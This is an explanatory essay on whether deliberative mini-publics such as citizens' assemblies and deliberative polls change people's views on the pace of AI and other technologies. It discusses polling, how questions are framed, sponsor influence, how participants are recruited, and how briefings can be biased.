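# Does structured public deliberation change views on the pace of technological change?

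## What a deliberative mini-public is and what "pace" means

A deliberative mini-public is a small group of citizens who learn about a public issue, discuss it and then record what they think. Organisers usually choose the members partly by lottery, so that the group roughly resembles the wider population in age, gender, education and similar traits. Governments, universities and, more recently, technology companies have commissioned such groups on subjects ranging from voting systems to genetically modified food. The aim is to find out what ordinary people would conclude if they had time and information that most lack.

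Direct evidence on whether taking part changes people's views on the speed of technological change is thin, because it is hard to find deliberations whose organisers asked about pace itself both before and after the discussion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, drew 65 policy proposals from four large American exercises held between 2019 and 2023. Six of their twelve topics concern AI, but all six are about how chatbots should behave, such as how human-like they should be, rather than how fast they should be built. These four exercises are a small sample of the more than 150 held by the Stanford laboratory that ran them, but their choice of questions is typical. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, asked members of an American forum on human enhancement whether the benefits would exceed the risks and whether the government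 should fund the research.

Those are proxy questions, which analysts use to study views on pace when nobody asked about pace itself. A person can think that a technology's benefits exceed its risks and still want it to arrive slowly. Another can want strict rules and fast progress within them. So a shift in answers to a proxy question is some evidence about views on pace, but further argument is needed to connect the two.

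### Why ask people after they have learned and talked

Polls are cheap, and they record what the public thinks now. Hamlett and colleagues argue that deliberation is often more helpful than polling when people start out knowing very little about an emerging technology. They studied the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Many people polled about that by phone in 2008 would probably have formed their opinions during the call.

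Hewitt and colleagues go further and use deliberation as a standard for judging other influences on opinion, in their case conversations with AI chatbots. People who disagree about politics will rarely agree on which way a view ought to move, but they may agree that a process for changing views is fair. In a well-run deliberation, participants learn new facts and hear from rival experts and from fellow citizens who disagree with them. The hope is that those who change their minds do so for reasons they can endorse.

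One objection to mini-publics is that the participants no longer resemble the public by the end, because they have read the briefing and questioned the experts and nobody else has. A minister who prefers their conclusion to a poll is choosing the views of a hypothetical public over those of the actual one. That is harmless if the minister wants to know where opinion might go once people look into a subject, but much less so if the minister wants a mandate. The argument for deliberation also depends on the quality of the exercise, because a slanted briefing can skew the participants' conclusions.

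### The four formats

Mini-publics come in four main formats, which differ in size and length and, more importantly, in what the members produce.

Consensus conferences originated in Denmark, where the Danish Board of Technology, then attached to the Danish parliament, began organising them in the late 1980s. For each conference, the Board recruited a panel of non-experts, gave them background material and access to specialists, and helped them work towards recommendations they could all accept. It then presented the recommendations to parliament, the press and the public.

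Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in the early 1970s. Like a trial jury, a small group hears witnesses over a few days and delivers its findings.

Another American political scientist, James Fishkin, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Organisers first survey a random, representative sample on a set of proposals. They then send the participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups, and let them question competing experts. At the end, everybody answers the same questions again. The result is the difference between the two sets of answers, and the group writes nothing together. The four American polls that Hewitt and colleagues used had between 393 and 962 participants.

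A citizens' assembly is the most demanding kind of mini-public for its members. British Columbia's 2004 assembly had 160 members and spread its work on the province's voting system over most of a year.

| Format | Typical size | Typical length | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 10 to 15 | Preparatory weekends, then a conference of a few days | Background papers; experts who answer the panel's questions | A joint written report |
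| Citizens' jury | 12 to 25 | 2 to 5 days | Testimony from witnesses | A short set of recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | A few hundred | Often one weekend | Balanced briefing, small-group discussion, rival experts | Individual answers from before and after |
| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 160 or so | Several weekends over some months | Successive rounds of evidence and discussion | Recommendations, with votes |

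The last column matters most for judging whether views changed. A consensus conference produces a joint report with reasons and a compromise, which a legislator may find more useful than a table of percentages, but the report doesn't record what participants thought at the start. A deliberative poll records those initial views but doesn't produce a compromise.

Organisers can combine the two. The 2008 forum on human enhancement was an American adaptation of the Danish model, with 74 people at six sites. Each participant received a 61-page background document. An oversight committee that included a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology had reviewed drafts of it for accuracy and balance. The participants met in person for a weekend, joined nine two-hour online sessions with members from the other sites, and met again for a second weekend, when each site wrote its own consensus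 report. They also filled in a questionnaire at the start and at the end. Hamlett and colleagues paid them $500 each.

### What "pace" means

In autumn 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began to call for limits on their own speed. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their systems, though without halting training. He listed more time for public deliberation among the benefits. Landemore and Tang (2026), who want a global citizens' assembly on the matter, report in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable "superintelligence"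 becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, and they left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The same day Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects an outright pause as neither feasible nor desirable. If society is to decide, someone has to define the question and find out what people think.

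The pace of technological change is the speed at which people research, release or adopt a technology. It is separate from whether the technology is good and what rules should govern it. The three speeds are also distinct, and people who say that AI is "moving too fast" may mean any of them.

Speed of research is how quickly developers make a technology more capable. The companies mostly mean this one, and so does Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, a post on an economics blog that defines "pacing" as deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities. No agreed gauge of it exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts forward three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. (Oversight is really a matter of control,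 which shows how easily the subject drifts.)

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss instead, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with the company's own figures and some reservations. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and keep improving its models. Specialists have not settled on a unit of pace, so the members of a citizens' panel are unlikely to share one.

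Speed of release is how soon developers let other people use what they have built. It can change separately from the pace of research, since a company can train a powerful model and keep it in-house, or release an old one more widely. Two of Anthropic's recent measures concern research and development inside the company. One is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, described in a passage by Amodei that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces. The other is a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) covers both, but first describes Anthropic as holding off the release of its next model. Delaying training will probably delay release too, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had finished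 the model and was withholding it. If a professional reporter can confuse research with release, participants in a deliberation will too unless somebody explains the difference.

Speed of adoption is how quickly people and organisations start using a technology. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of American adults who use AI chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, though the rise is approximate because Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Adoption is often what worries people most. A truck driver in Minnesota, interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. A six-week delay in training a language model would do very little for him. He might reasonably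 be indifferent to the speed of research and alarmed by the speed of adoption, while a hospital patient waiting for a better diagnostic tool could feel the reverse.

### What ordinary polls find

Polls that ask Americans directly whether AI is going too fast give fairly consistent answers. The most recent large poll is the Associated Press-NORC survey of September 2026, which has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 points. Labow (2026) summarises it in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pew asked a similar question in February. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* covers a poll of registered voters, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives that poll's exact figures and dates it to January.

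| Survey | Sample | What respondents judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | How AI technology in the US is "developing" | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Pew, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | How AI is "advancing" | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | How the "use" of AI is moving | 59% | 33% | 6% | not reported |

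In early May, YouGov (2026) found in a poll for *The Economist* that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. In a similar poll a few weeks later, 22% thought the pace was about right and only 1% thought it was too slow. Across all these surveys, roughly six or seven Americans in ten say AI is advancing too fast, and very few say it is advancing too slowly.

The poll results vary more in the details than in the main finding. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did. Its "too fast" figure is almost the same as AP-NORC's, but its "about right" figure is eight points lower. Some people may choose "about right" when they have no view, though the surveys also differ in date and wording. The size of the party gap varies too. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly; in AP-NORC's, in late September,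 the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it, and Republicans may have followed his lead, but two polls from different firms are not enough to establish that.

Wording matters more than these differences suggest. Fox asked about the use of AI, which is closer to adoption than to research, and separately found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. RealClearPolling combined these results and reported that voters think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate properly, which is a different opinion that the quoted figures do not establish. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% less fast. This question measures surprise, and people who welcome fast development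 could also answer that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

The larger gap in the polls concerns trade-offs. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Many respondents must therefore hold several of these priorities at once, and the survey did not require them to rank these. People can also tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast without considering what they might give up by slowing it down. Members of a mini-public would have to hear one person explain that a slower pace could mean later medical treatments or a smaller lead over China, and another explain why it might be worth it, before answering the question again.

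## Deciding what to ask about pace

The organisers' choice of question limits what they can learn, however good the discussion is. If they want to know what people think about the speed of a technology, they can choose from at least six questions, but only two of them mention speed and the other four are proxies.

### Six questions and what they measure

The most direct question is "Is AI developing too fast?" People answer it by comparing how fast they believe AI is moving with how fast they want it to move, and deliberation can change either. Someone who learns from the briefing that AI is advancing faster than they had assumed may switch from "about right" to "too fast" while wanting the same speed as before. People may also take "developing" to mean research, release or adoption.

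Asking whether development should pause until some condition is met is closer to asking about a decision a government could make, but people's answers depend heavily on the condition. A pause until independent testers have examined a model might last weeks, while a pause until scientists prove it harmless might never end. "Until it is safe" could mean either. Opposition to a pause is just as hard to interpret, because people can reject a pause and still want a slowdown, as Amodei does.

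Whether public research money should rise or fall is a question about budget priorities. It works best as a proxy for pace where the state pays for most of the research. Private companies pay for the most capable AI models, so a cut in public grants might barely slow their development. A participant could also want more public money for safety research, or less because they want lower taxes.

When people judge whether benefits exceed risks, they compare having a technology with not having it. Pace is about having it sooner or later.

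Support for stricter rules measures how much constraint people want, but rules affect speed in different ways. Requiring approval before release would probably slow release, while requiring labels on AI-generated images would hardly slow anything. Clear rules on liability could speed up adoption if hospitals are holding back because they don't know who pays when a system makes a mistake.

Finally, organisers can ask how much economic growth people would give up for more safety. The answer reflects respondents' views on pace only if they accept that slower development reduces growth and improves safety, and some will doubt one or the other. The size of the sacrifice is also hard to picture. Growth of 1.5% a year instead of 2% leaves the economy about 9% smaller after 20 years, so organisers who present the sacrifice as half a percentage point may well get a different answer from those who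 present it as 9%.

The proxies can be poor measures of people's views on pace. In an invented example, a nurse named Anna joins a weekend deliberation on AI in hospitals. She learns that an AI system can spot tumours that radiologists miss, and that her hospital could buy it without any independent test. She answers the same three questions before and after the deliberation.

| Question | Anna before | Anna after | Tempting inference |
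|---|---|---|---|
| Do the benefits exceed the risks? (10 = benefits far greater) | 5 | 8 | She wants AI sooner |
| Are stricter rules needed? (10 = much stricter) | 5 | 9 | She wants AI later |
| Should hospitals adopt AI faster or more slowly than now? | No view | No view | None |

Anna's answers are consistent. She is keener on the technology and wants independent tests, but she can't say how fast hospitals should go because nobody has told her whether the tests would take two weeks or two years. An analyst who saw only her answer on benefits would conclude that deliberation had made her favour faster adoption, while one who saw only her answer on rules would conclude the opposite. If 200 participants all answered as Anna did, the organisers would find large shifts on both proxies and no shift on pace.

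### Who sets the agenda

The sponsor of a deliberation pays for it and usually sets its question. If the sponsor asks only how a product should behave, it will not find out whether people think the product should be released yet.

Technology companies now sponsor some public deliberations. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers each company's reasons for commissioning its project, the remit it gave participants, the design of the deliberation and the results, and compares the projects with the broader aspirations of deliberative democracy. Anyone judging such an exercise could work through the same points. The remit is a good place to start because it sets what participants may consider.

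Meta publishes the guiding questions of most of its forums, and none of those it lists is about whether or when to release a product. In 2023 it asked what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users, and in 2024 how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". In 2025 it asked how expectations of privacy would evolve as wearable devices "become more ubiquitous". That wording presupposes that the devices will spread, so a participant who thought smart glasses should stay rare would have had to dispute the question before answering it. Meta also asked who should decide the rules for wearables, which is a more open question.

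The companies have a decent case for asking narrow questions, because their staff can act on the answers and most participants know more about using a chatbot than about training one. Meta chose bullying in closed virtual spaces as the topic of a 2022 forum so that participants could advise on its own products. It says the forum contributed directly to the addition of an automatic speech-detection tool to Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, adds that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) describes the companies' early efforts as "clearly imperfect" but valuable, because they teach organisations how to run such processes and may lead to something with more influence.

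These are good reasons to ask about behaviour, but they don't rule out other questions. Meta says that it looks for topics that matter to society, involve hard trade-offs and affect more than a single product. The timing of releases could meet all three criteria, and Meta can act on an answer about when to launch its own products. Its head of governance, writing in The Hill in 2022, described the forums' recommendations as non-binding, so the company could still launch a product if a forum answered "not yet", though it would have to do so in public.

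Governments also narrow the agenda. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, attended every session of two European panels. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 citizens what "vision, principles, and actions" should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question of whether to develop them at all was outside the scope. More than a quarter of the citizens' 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, and only one mentioned binding legislation.

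One of the three questions put to the Belgian government's 2024 panel on AI was broad enough for participants to answer that AI should develop more slowly. It asked for their view on "the further evolution and development" of AI in Europe. But the organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, which makes slowing down sound like falling further behind. They also changed the line-up of experts for the last session because they thought participants had been too critical of AI early on. So the presentations can favour one answer even when the commissioner words the question neutrally.

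Petit and Oleart conclude that the panels served to build support for existing policy. They are open critics of this kind of panel, and they had no comparison group. Members of a panel given a wider question might also have asked for investment. Still, a sponsor who never offers people the choice of going slower can't cite their recommendations as support for going ahead at the current speed.

The problem extends beyond these two panels. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies dependence on sponsors and organising committees as the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, which have mostly struggled to redefine the issues they were given. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes giving boards of randomly selected citizens the authority to govern the algorithms of large platforms. A board with similar power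 over AI developers could raise the timing of a release whenever it liked. A less drastic remedy is to leave the sponsor in place but let participants add to the question or reject it.

### Which parts of the question belong to citizens

A sponsor willing to ask about pace might still doubt that ordinary people can answer. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits for emergencies in advance and leave officials to act within them.

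*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, uses a similar division. Participants first hear about their mandate and the AI system under review. They then discuss what freedom means in that context and judge whether the system constrains or enables it in areas such as work, health and education. They produce a log of arguments and, where possible, a consensus, but no numbers.

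Views on pace combine values with forecasts. Suppose two people agree on how much medical progress and avoiding disasters matter, but one thinks rapid AI development carries a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe and the other thinks 1 in 10,000. They will probably disagree about how fast AI should develop, and discussing values won't settle it. Organisers can't simply give them the right figure, because experts disagree about it too.

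One way round this is for organisers to ask conditional questions, such as what participants would want if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10, then 1 in 100, then 1 in 10,000. The probability at which people stop wanting a slowdown partly reflects their values, and policymakers can apply it to whatever forecast they find most credible. However, such questions are tiring, and some participants will refuse to accept a premise they think is false.

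Handing "technical" matters to experts is also risky because the sponsor decides what counts as technical. A company might say that only engineers can judge whether a model is ready for release. Engineers can estimate how often it will give dangerous advice, but they have no special authority on what rate is acceptable.

### Asking too early or too late

The timing of a deliberation also matters. In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

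Both halves of this problem appear in the European panels. On the second day of the virtual worlds panel, before participants had learned much about the technology, they made magazine collages of virtual worlds in 2050. Petit and Oleart report that these visions became the foundation of the final recommendations. In the last session, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. If the Commission had asked these people about pace, they would have been judging the speed of something largely imaginary. The Belgian panel first met 11 weeks after the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. That was too late to influence the Act, but still in time for the EU's five-year strategic agenda, adopted that June.

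There may be no single right moment to consult the public about a technology. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and argues that changes in how science and industry work have made those assumptions doubtful. With AI, for example, about half of American adults already use chatbots, so a panel on whether to introduce them would come too late, while a panel on superintelligence would have to discuss systems nobody has used. An exercise on "the pace of AI" that doesn't separate chatbots from superintelligence will have both problems.

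Collingridge proposed keeping technology correctable instead of relying on better predictions. Genus and Stirling describe several of his methods, including keeping a range of technical options open so that society does not come to depend on one. A slower pace can lengthen the time between discovering a harm and losing the ability to fix it, although this helps little if nobody uses the extra time. Organisers can therefore ask participants which decisions they want to keep reversible, which takes less guesswork than asking what 2050 should look like. Asking early doesn't guarantee influence, however. Genus and Stirling note the criticism that public engagement has remained marginal while institutions make the key commitments elsewhere, often even earlier.

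### A draft remit

The following wording would suit a public sponsor that wants to know about pace itself:

> Your briefing describes how fast AI is moving today. Compared with that, should each of the following go faster, go more slowly or stay about the same over the next three years: (a) companies' work on more capable AI systems, (b) the release of new systems to the public, and (c) the use of AI in workplaces and public services? You may answer differently for each or say that you have no view. Please explain what drawbacks you would accept for your choice, what would change your mind, and which decisions should stay reversible. You do not need to predict what AI will be able to do or design technical tests. You may add questions or say that speed is the wrong thing to ask about. The sponsor will reply publicly to each recommendation within three months and give reasons for any it rejects.

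The briefing fixes the starting point for comparison, so "faster" means the same thing in both questionnaires even if participants hear in between that a company has sped up or slowed down. Participants judge research, release and adoption separately because they may want a different speed for each. They can also say they have no view, because people like Anna might otherwise tick "about the same". Three years is short enough to keep the discussion close to products that people can examine, and the sponsor can repeat the exercise when the period ends.

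The remit doesn't mention benefits, risks or rules. Organisers can ask about those separately in the questionnaire, but should not count the answers as views on speed. "What you would accept in return" applies to people who want to go faster and to people who want to slow down, since both give something up. Asking participants what would change their minds lets them name conditions, such as a successful safety test, without having to choose for or against a pause.

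The right to add questions or reject the premise limits the sponsor's control of the agenda. Some sponsors will dislike this because they may pay for an answer to a question they didn't ask. On the promise to reply, DemocracyNext's guide for organisers, *Before the assembly*, describes a public institution's commitment to take the recommendations into account as people's main motivation for taking part. A sponsor with no power over the companies' research should say so at the start and explain what it could do with an answer to (a).

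## Choosing and briefing the participants

Even a well-worded question about pace can produce a misleading answer if participants differ from the public or have heard only half the argument. Most organisers choose participants by lottery, a method known as sortition. An open call tends to attract people who already feel strongly, as with the self-selected respondents to GM Nation, a British public debate on genetically modified food. A lottery is fair to everyone who enters, but most people don't enter, so the participants can still differ from the public.

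### From invitation to attendance

The usual lottery has two stages. Organisers send invitations to a large random sample of the population and then draw the members from those who volunteer. *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, a guide from FIDE, a non-profit that designs citizens' assemblies across Europe, gives an example in which organisers want to draw 40 members from 400 volunteers. If 5% of people say yes, the organisers need to send about 8,000 letters.

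Recruitment methods can bias the sample before anyone replies. Voter rolls omit residents who can't vote or haven't registered, and DemocracyNext advises against relying on them alone. Irish organisers switched from door-to-door recruitment to letters after finding that some of the polling company's staff were skipping homes and signing up whoever was easy to reach.

A 5% response is realistic. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 cases in an OECD database. The rates are hard to compare. For a 2017 British assembly on Brexit, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the acceptance rate was 55% or 23%, depending on whether acceptance means being interested or agreeing to enter the pool. Some practitioners expect better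 pay and permanent assemblies to raise acceptance, citing rates above 10% in Ireland and Belgium. Spada and Peixoto reply that the latest OECD figures are 10% and 7.5% for two Irish assemblies and 3% for a Belgian one.

Refusals can skew the group of participants if people's reasons for declining are related to the topic. Drawing on earlier research, Spada and Peixoto list scheduling conflicts and a dislike of public meetings, but also alienation from politics and doubt that the exercise will have any effect. Someone who thinks technology companies will do as they please has a reason to decline, and probably also has a view on the pace of AI.

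The pool of volunteers is therefore "typically very skewed", according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). Organisers correct part of the skew by setting quotas for the second lottery. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. Between 30 and 36 of the 100 members have a college degree. Many groups of volunteers could meet those quotas, so software picks one at random. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) sets out a rule for this step that leaves organisers no discretion, so nobody can suspect them of choosing the panel they wanted. Volunteers still report their own traits, so if the pool is short of people without degrees, a graduate can improve their odds of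 selection by claiming not to have one.

Some of the chosen members don't turn up, and months can pass between the lottery and the first session. Assos and colleagues found that dropout across 25 American and Canadian assemblies was higher among young people, racial minorities and people with the least education. They suspect that people with little money find it harder to work around a sick child or an extra shift. Paying members and providing childcare both help. FIDE gives the usual range of pay as €50 to €100 a day.

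Organisers also choose alternates, but they must do so before they know who will be missing. Some recruit a second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On data from real assemblies, their method gave better representation with fewer alternates.

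### Why the right ages can come with the wrong views

Quotas control only the traits organisers include, so a panel can have the right number of pensioners and graduates and still contain far too many AI enthusiasts.

The views of a small group can differ from the public's by chance alone. The median mini-public in the OECD database has 40 members. In September's AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. If organisers drew 40 Americans at random and all of them attended, the share who thought so could easily be anywhere from 49% to 79%. With 400 people, the range would shrink to about five points either side of 64%.

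Quotas on separate traits don't control how those traits are combined either. A panel could meet its targets for age and education even if all its young members were graduates and none of its older members were. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel would need at least 1,250 people to cover every combination of gender and four other traits, if each of those four were divided into five equal groups.

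Self-selection is harder to deal with because it doesn't shrink as the group grows. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on recruitment for an Austrian citizens' assembly. Under the standard invitation, participants differed from the population in locus of control, which is how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. Hardly any organisers set a quota for this trait, though it could easily affect how someone feels about rapid technological change.

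Organisers can check for such differences by asking volunteers a question that a good national survey has already asked. Scotland's 2020 climate assembly did this with a question on attitudes to climate change and allocated seats in proportion to the national answers, so that critics couldn't dismiss the members as climate activists. Climate Assembly UK also compared its 110 members with a poll. It had deliberately over-recruited from groups likely to drop out, and ended up with about three more people who were unconcerned about climate change than strict proportion required. Even then, the members who filled in the evaluation surveys were slightly more concerned than the membership as a whole, according to an evaluation published by Involve, a British charity. Organisers therefore need to repeat the check on the people whose answers they analyse.

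The AP-NORC question would work for selecting a panel on pace by opinion. A 100-member American panel would then have about 64 people who think AI is developing too fast, 27 who think the speed is about right and 8 who think it is too slow. FIDE warns that selecting on opinions can look like rigging the result, and volunteers can misstate an opinion with less risk of being caught than if they misstate their age. Publishing the targets before the lottery would address the suspicion of rigging but not the misstated opinions. Selecting on opinions still seems worth doing for AI, because a panel that starts out much keener on it than the public will be easy to dismiss whatever it concludes.

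### Recruitment for Meta's 2023 forum

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually full recruitment figures for Meta's forum on AI chatbots, a deliberative poll held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. YouGov interviewed members of its online panels and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions. Of those who said yes, the organisers assigned some to the forum and the rest to a control group that would answer the questionnaires but not join the discussions.

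| Stage | Forum | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 16,344 in all | |
| Expressed interest | 5,476 in all | |
| Assigned | 3,974 | 1,502 |
| Completed | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| Completed, as share of assigned | 39% | 74% |

(The report's text puts the number interviewed in Spain at 3,897 and its table at 3,987. The total of 16,344 matches the table.)

Fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part in the forum. All of them had already volunteered once, by joining a YouGov panel.

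The gap between 39% and 74% makes the two groups harder to compare. Forum members had to give up a weekend, while the control group only had to fill in a second questionnaire. Even if the groups were identical when the organisers divided them, the people who remained at the end may have differed.

Chang and colleagues compared the opinions that participants and the control group held of 36 proposals before the event. They found significant differences on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain, one in the United States and 13 in Germany. Chance would produce about two in 36 comparisons, so the groups in Brazil, Spain and the United States look well matched. German participants were less willing than the control group to let people have romantic relationships with chatbots (3.8 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale) and to let chatbots use people's online activity to personalise their answers (4.0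 against 5.0).

These gaps are about as large as the effects the forum was meant to detect. The biggest change that Chang and colleagues attribute to deliberation in Germany was 1.0 points, on a proposal where the groups had started 0.7 points apart. They consider the gaps small and point out that both groups leaned the same way on each proposal. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change (difference-in-differences) removes a constant gap between the groups. It doesn't remove the bias that arises if people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots would have changed their views differently from the control group even without deliberating.

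This comparison also can't show whether the participants resembled the public, because both groups were volunteers. A better test would compare the volunteers with the 10,868 people who were interviewed and didn't express interest. The American participants seem to have had more experience of AI than the public. About 60% of them had used ChatGPT or something similar before the forum in October 2023, whereas Pew put chatbot use among American adults at 33% in 2024. The questions may not match exactly, but the gap is large, and American users were about 20 percentage points more favourable than non-users to humanlike chatbots. The report's description of the participants as "highly representative" is fair for gender and age, but much less well supported for experience of AI.

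### What weighting can repair

The standard remedy for a skewed sample is to weight the answers, counting those of under-represented groups more and those of over-represented groups less. YouGov weighted the answers from Meta's forum by age, gender, education and, in the United States, race, but not by attitudes.

Suppose that 60% of a country's adults have no degree, but only 40% of a panel's members lack one. On the panel, 70% of non-graduates and 40% of graduates want AI to slow down, which makes 52% overall. Weighting the panel to match the population's education levels raises this to 58%. That figure would be right if the non-graduates who took part had the same views as those who didn't. But if the most worried non-graduates stayed away, and 80% of all non-graduates want a slowdown, the true figure is 64%. Weighting would then have corrected only half the error, and no one could detect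 the rest from the panel's data alone.

Weighting also works only on questionnaires. Spada and Peixoto point out that members of an assembly have equal votes, and few people would accept a decision in which some members' votes counted one and a half times. Weighting also cannot supply an argument that nobody in the room made. If a panel has only one truck driver, analysts can count the driver's questionnaire five times, but the other members will have heard about the job from only one person who does it.

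### When AI runs the discussion

Organisers increasingly use software to moderate discussions. The platform for Meta's forum managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had stayed silent and intervened when someone was rude. Software moderation is cheaper than hiring a moderator for every small group, but it may affect who agrees to take part.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this with a survey experiment on 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans, and after each one asked how interested the person would be in taking part. Average interest was about 4 points, and attributing a task to AI lowered it by 0.3 points, a modest drop equal to roughly a seventh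 of the typical spread in the answers.

The drop was about 0.13 larger for each extra point on a scale of how risky people thought AI was, so someone two points above average would show nearly double the average drop. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no drop.

An AI moderator disproportionately puts off people who are worried about AI. That would be a minor problem for a panel on housing or pensions, but a panel on AI without these people will start out more relaxed about the pace of AI than the public is. Quotas for education won't bring them back, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the split between those who are put off and those who aren't doesn't follow the usual divides in education and income.

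The experiment measured what people said they would do, and many who express interest never attend. Meta's forum also did not show the expected pattern in Germany, where participants were more cautious about chatbots than the control group on several proposals. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that in other research, people who had tried AI mediation liked it, but few people who open an invitation have that experience to reassure them. A sponsor who wants a credible answer about the pace of AI would do well to pay for human moderators and mention them in the invitation.

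### Writing the briefing and picking the experts

Organisers need to inform participants without steering them. DemocracyNext recommends that a "content group" of experts with differing views prepare an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a list of speakers. The team that appoints this group includes the sponsor's representatives, so the sponsor has an indirect say in who writes the briefing. As safeguards, DemocracyNext recommends making the group's membership public, publishing all the materials and having a separate body, such as a university, oversee the process.

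Other exercises have divided the work of briefing participants differently. For Meta's forum, an advisory committee vetted the briefing, which listed arguments for and against each proposal. The committee also supplied many of the experts. For the 2008 American forum on human enhancement, the organisers coordinated the writing of the briefing themselves and chose both members of the committee that checked it.

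A briefing can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. A briefing on pace might begin, "AI is already helping doctors find tumours and could add trillions to the economy. Some people have concerns about safety." Another might begin, "Leading scientists warn that AI could cause human extinction. Supporters hope for economic benefits." Each makes specific claims for one side and mentions only the other side's concerns or hopes. Omissions are harder to spot. A briefing may explain what a country loses by falling behind but not how a slowdown would work, so participants never see going slower as a practical choice. One test is to show the draft to an AI developer and to someone campaigning for a pause, and ask each whether it includes their best argument.

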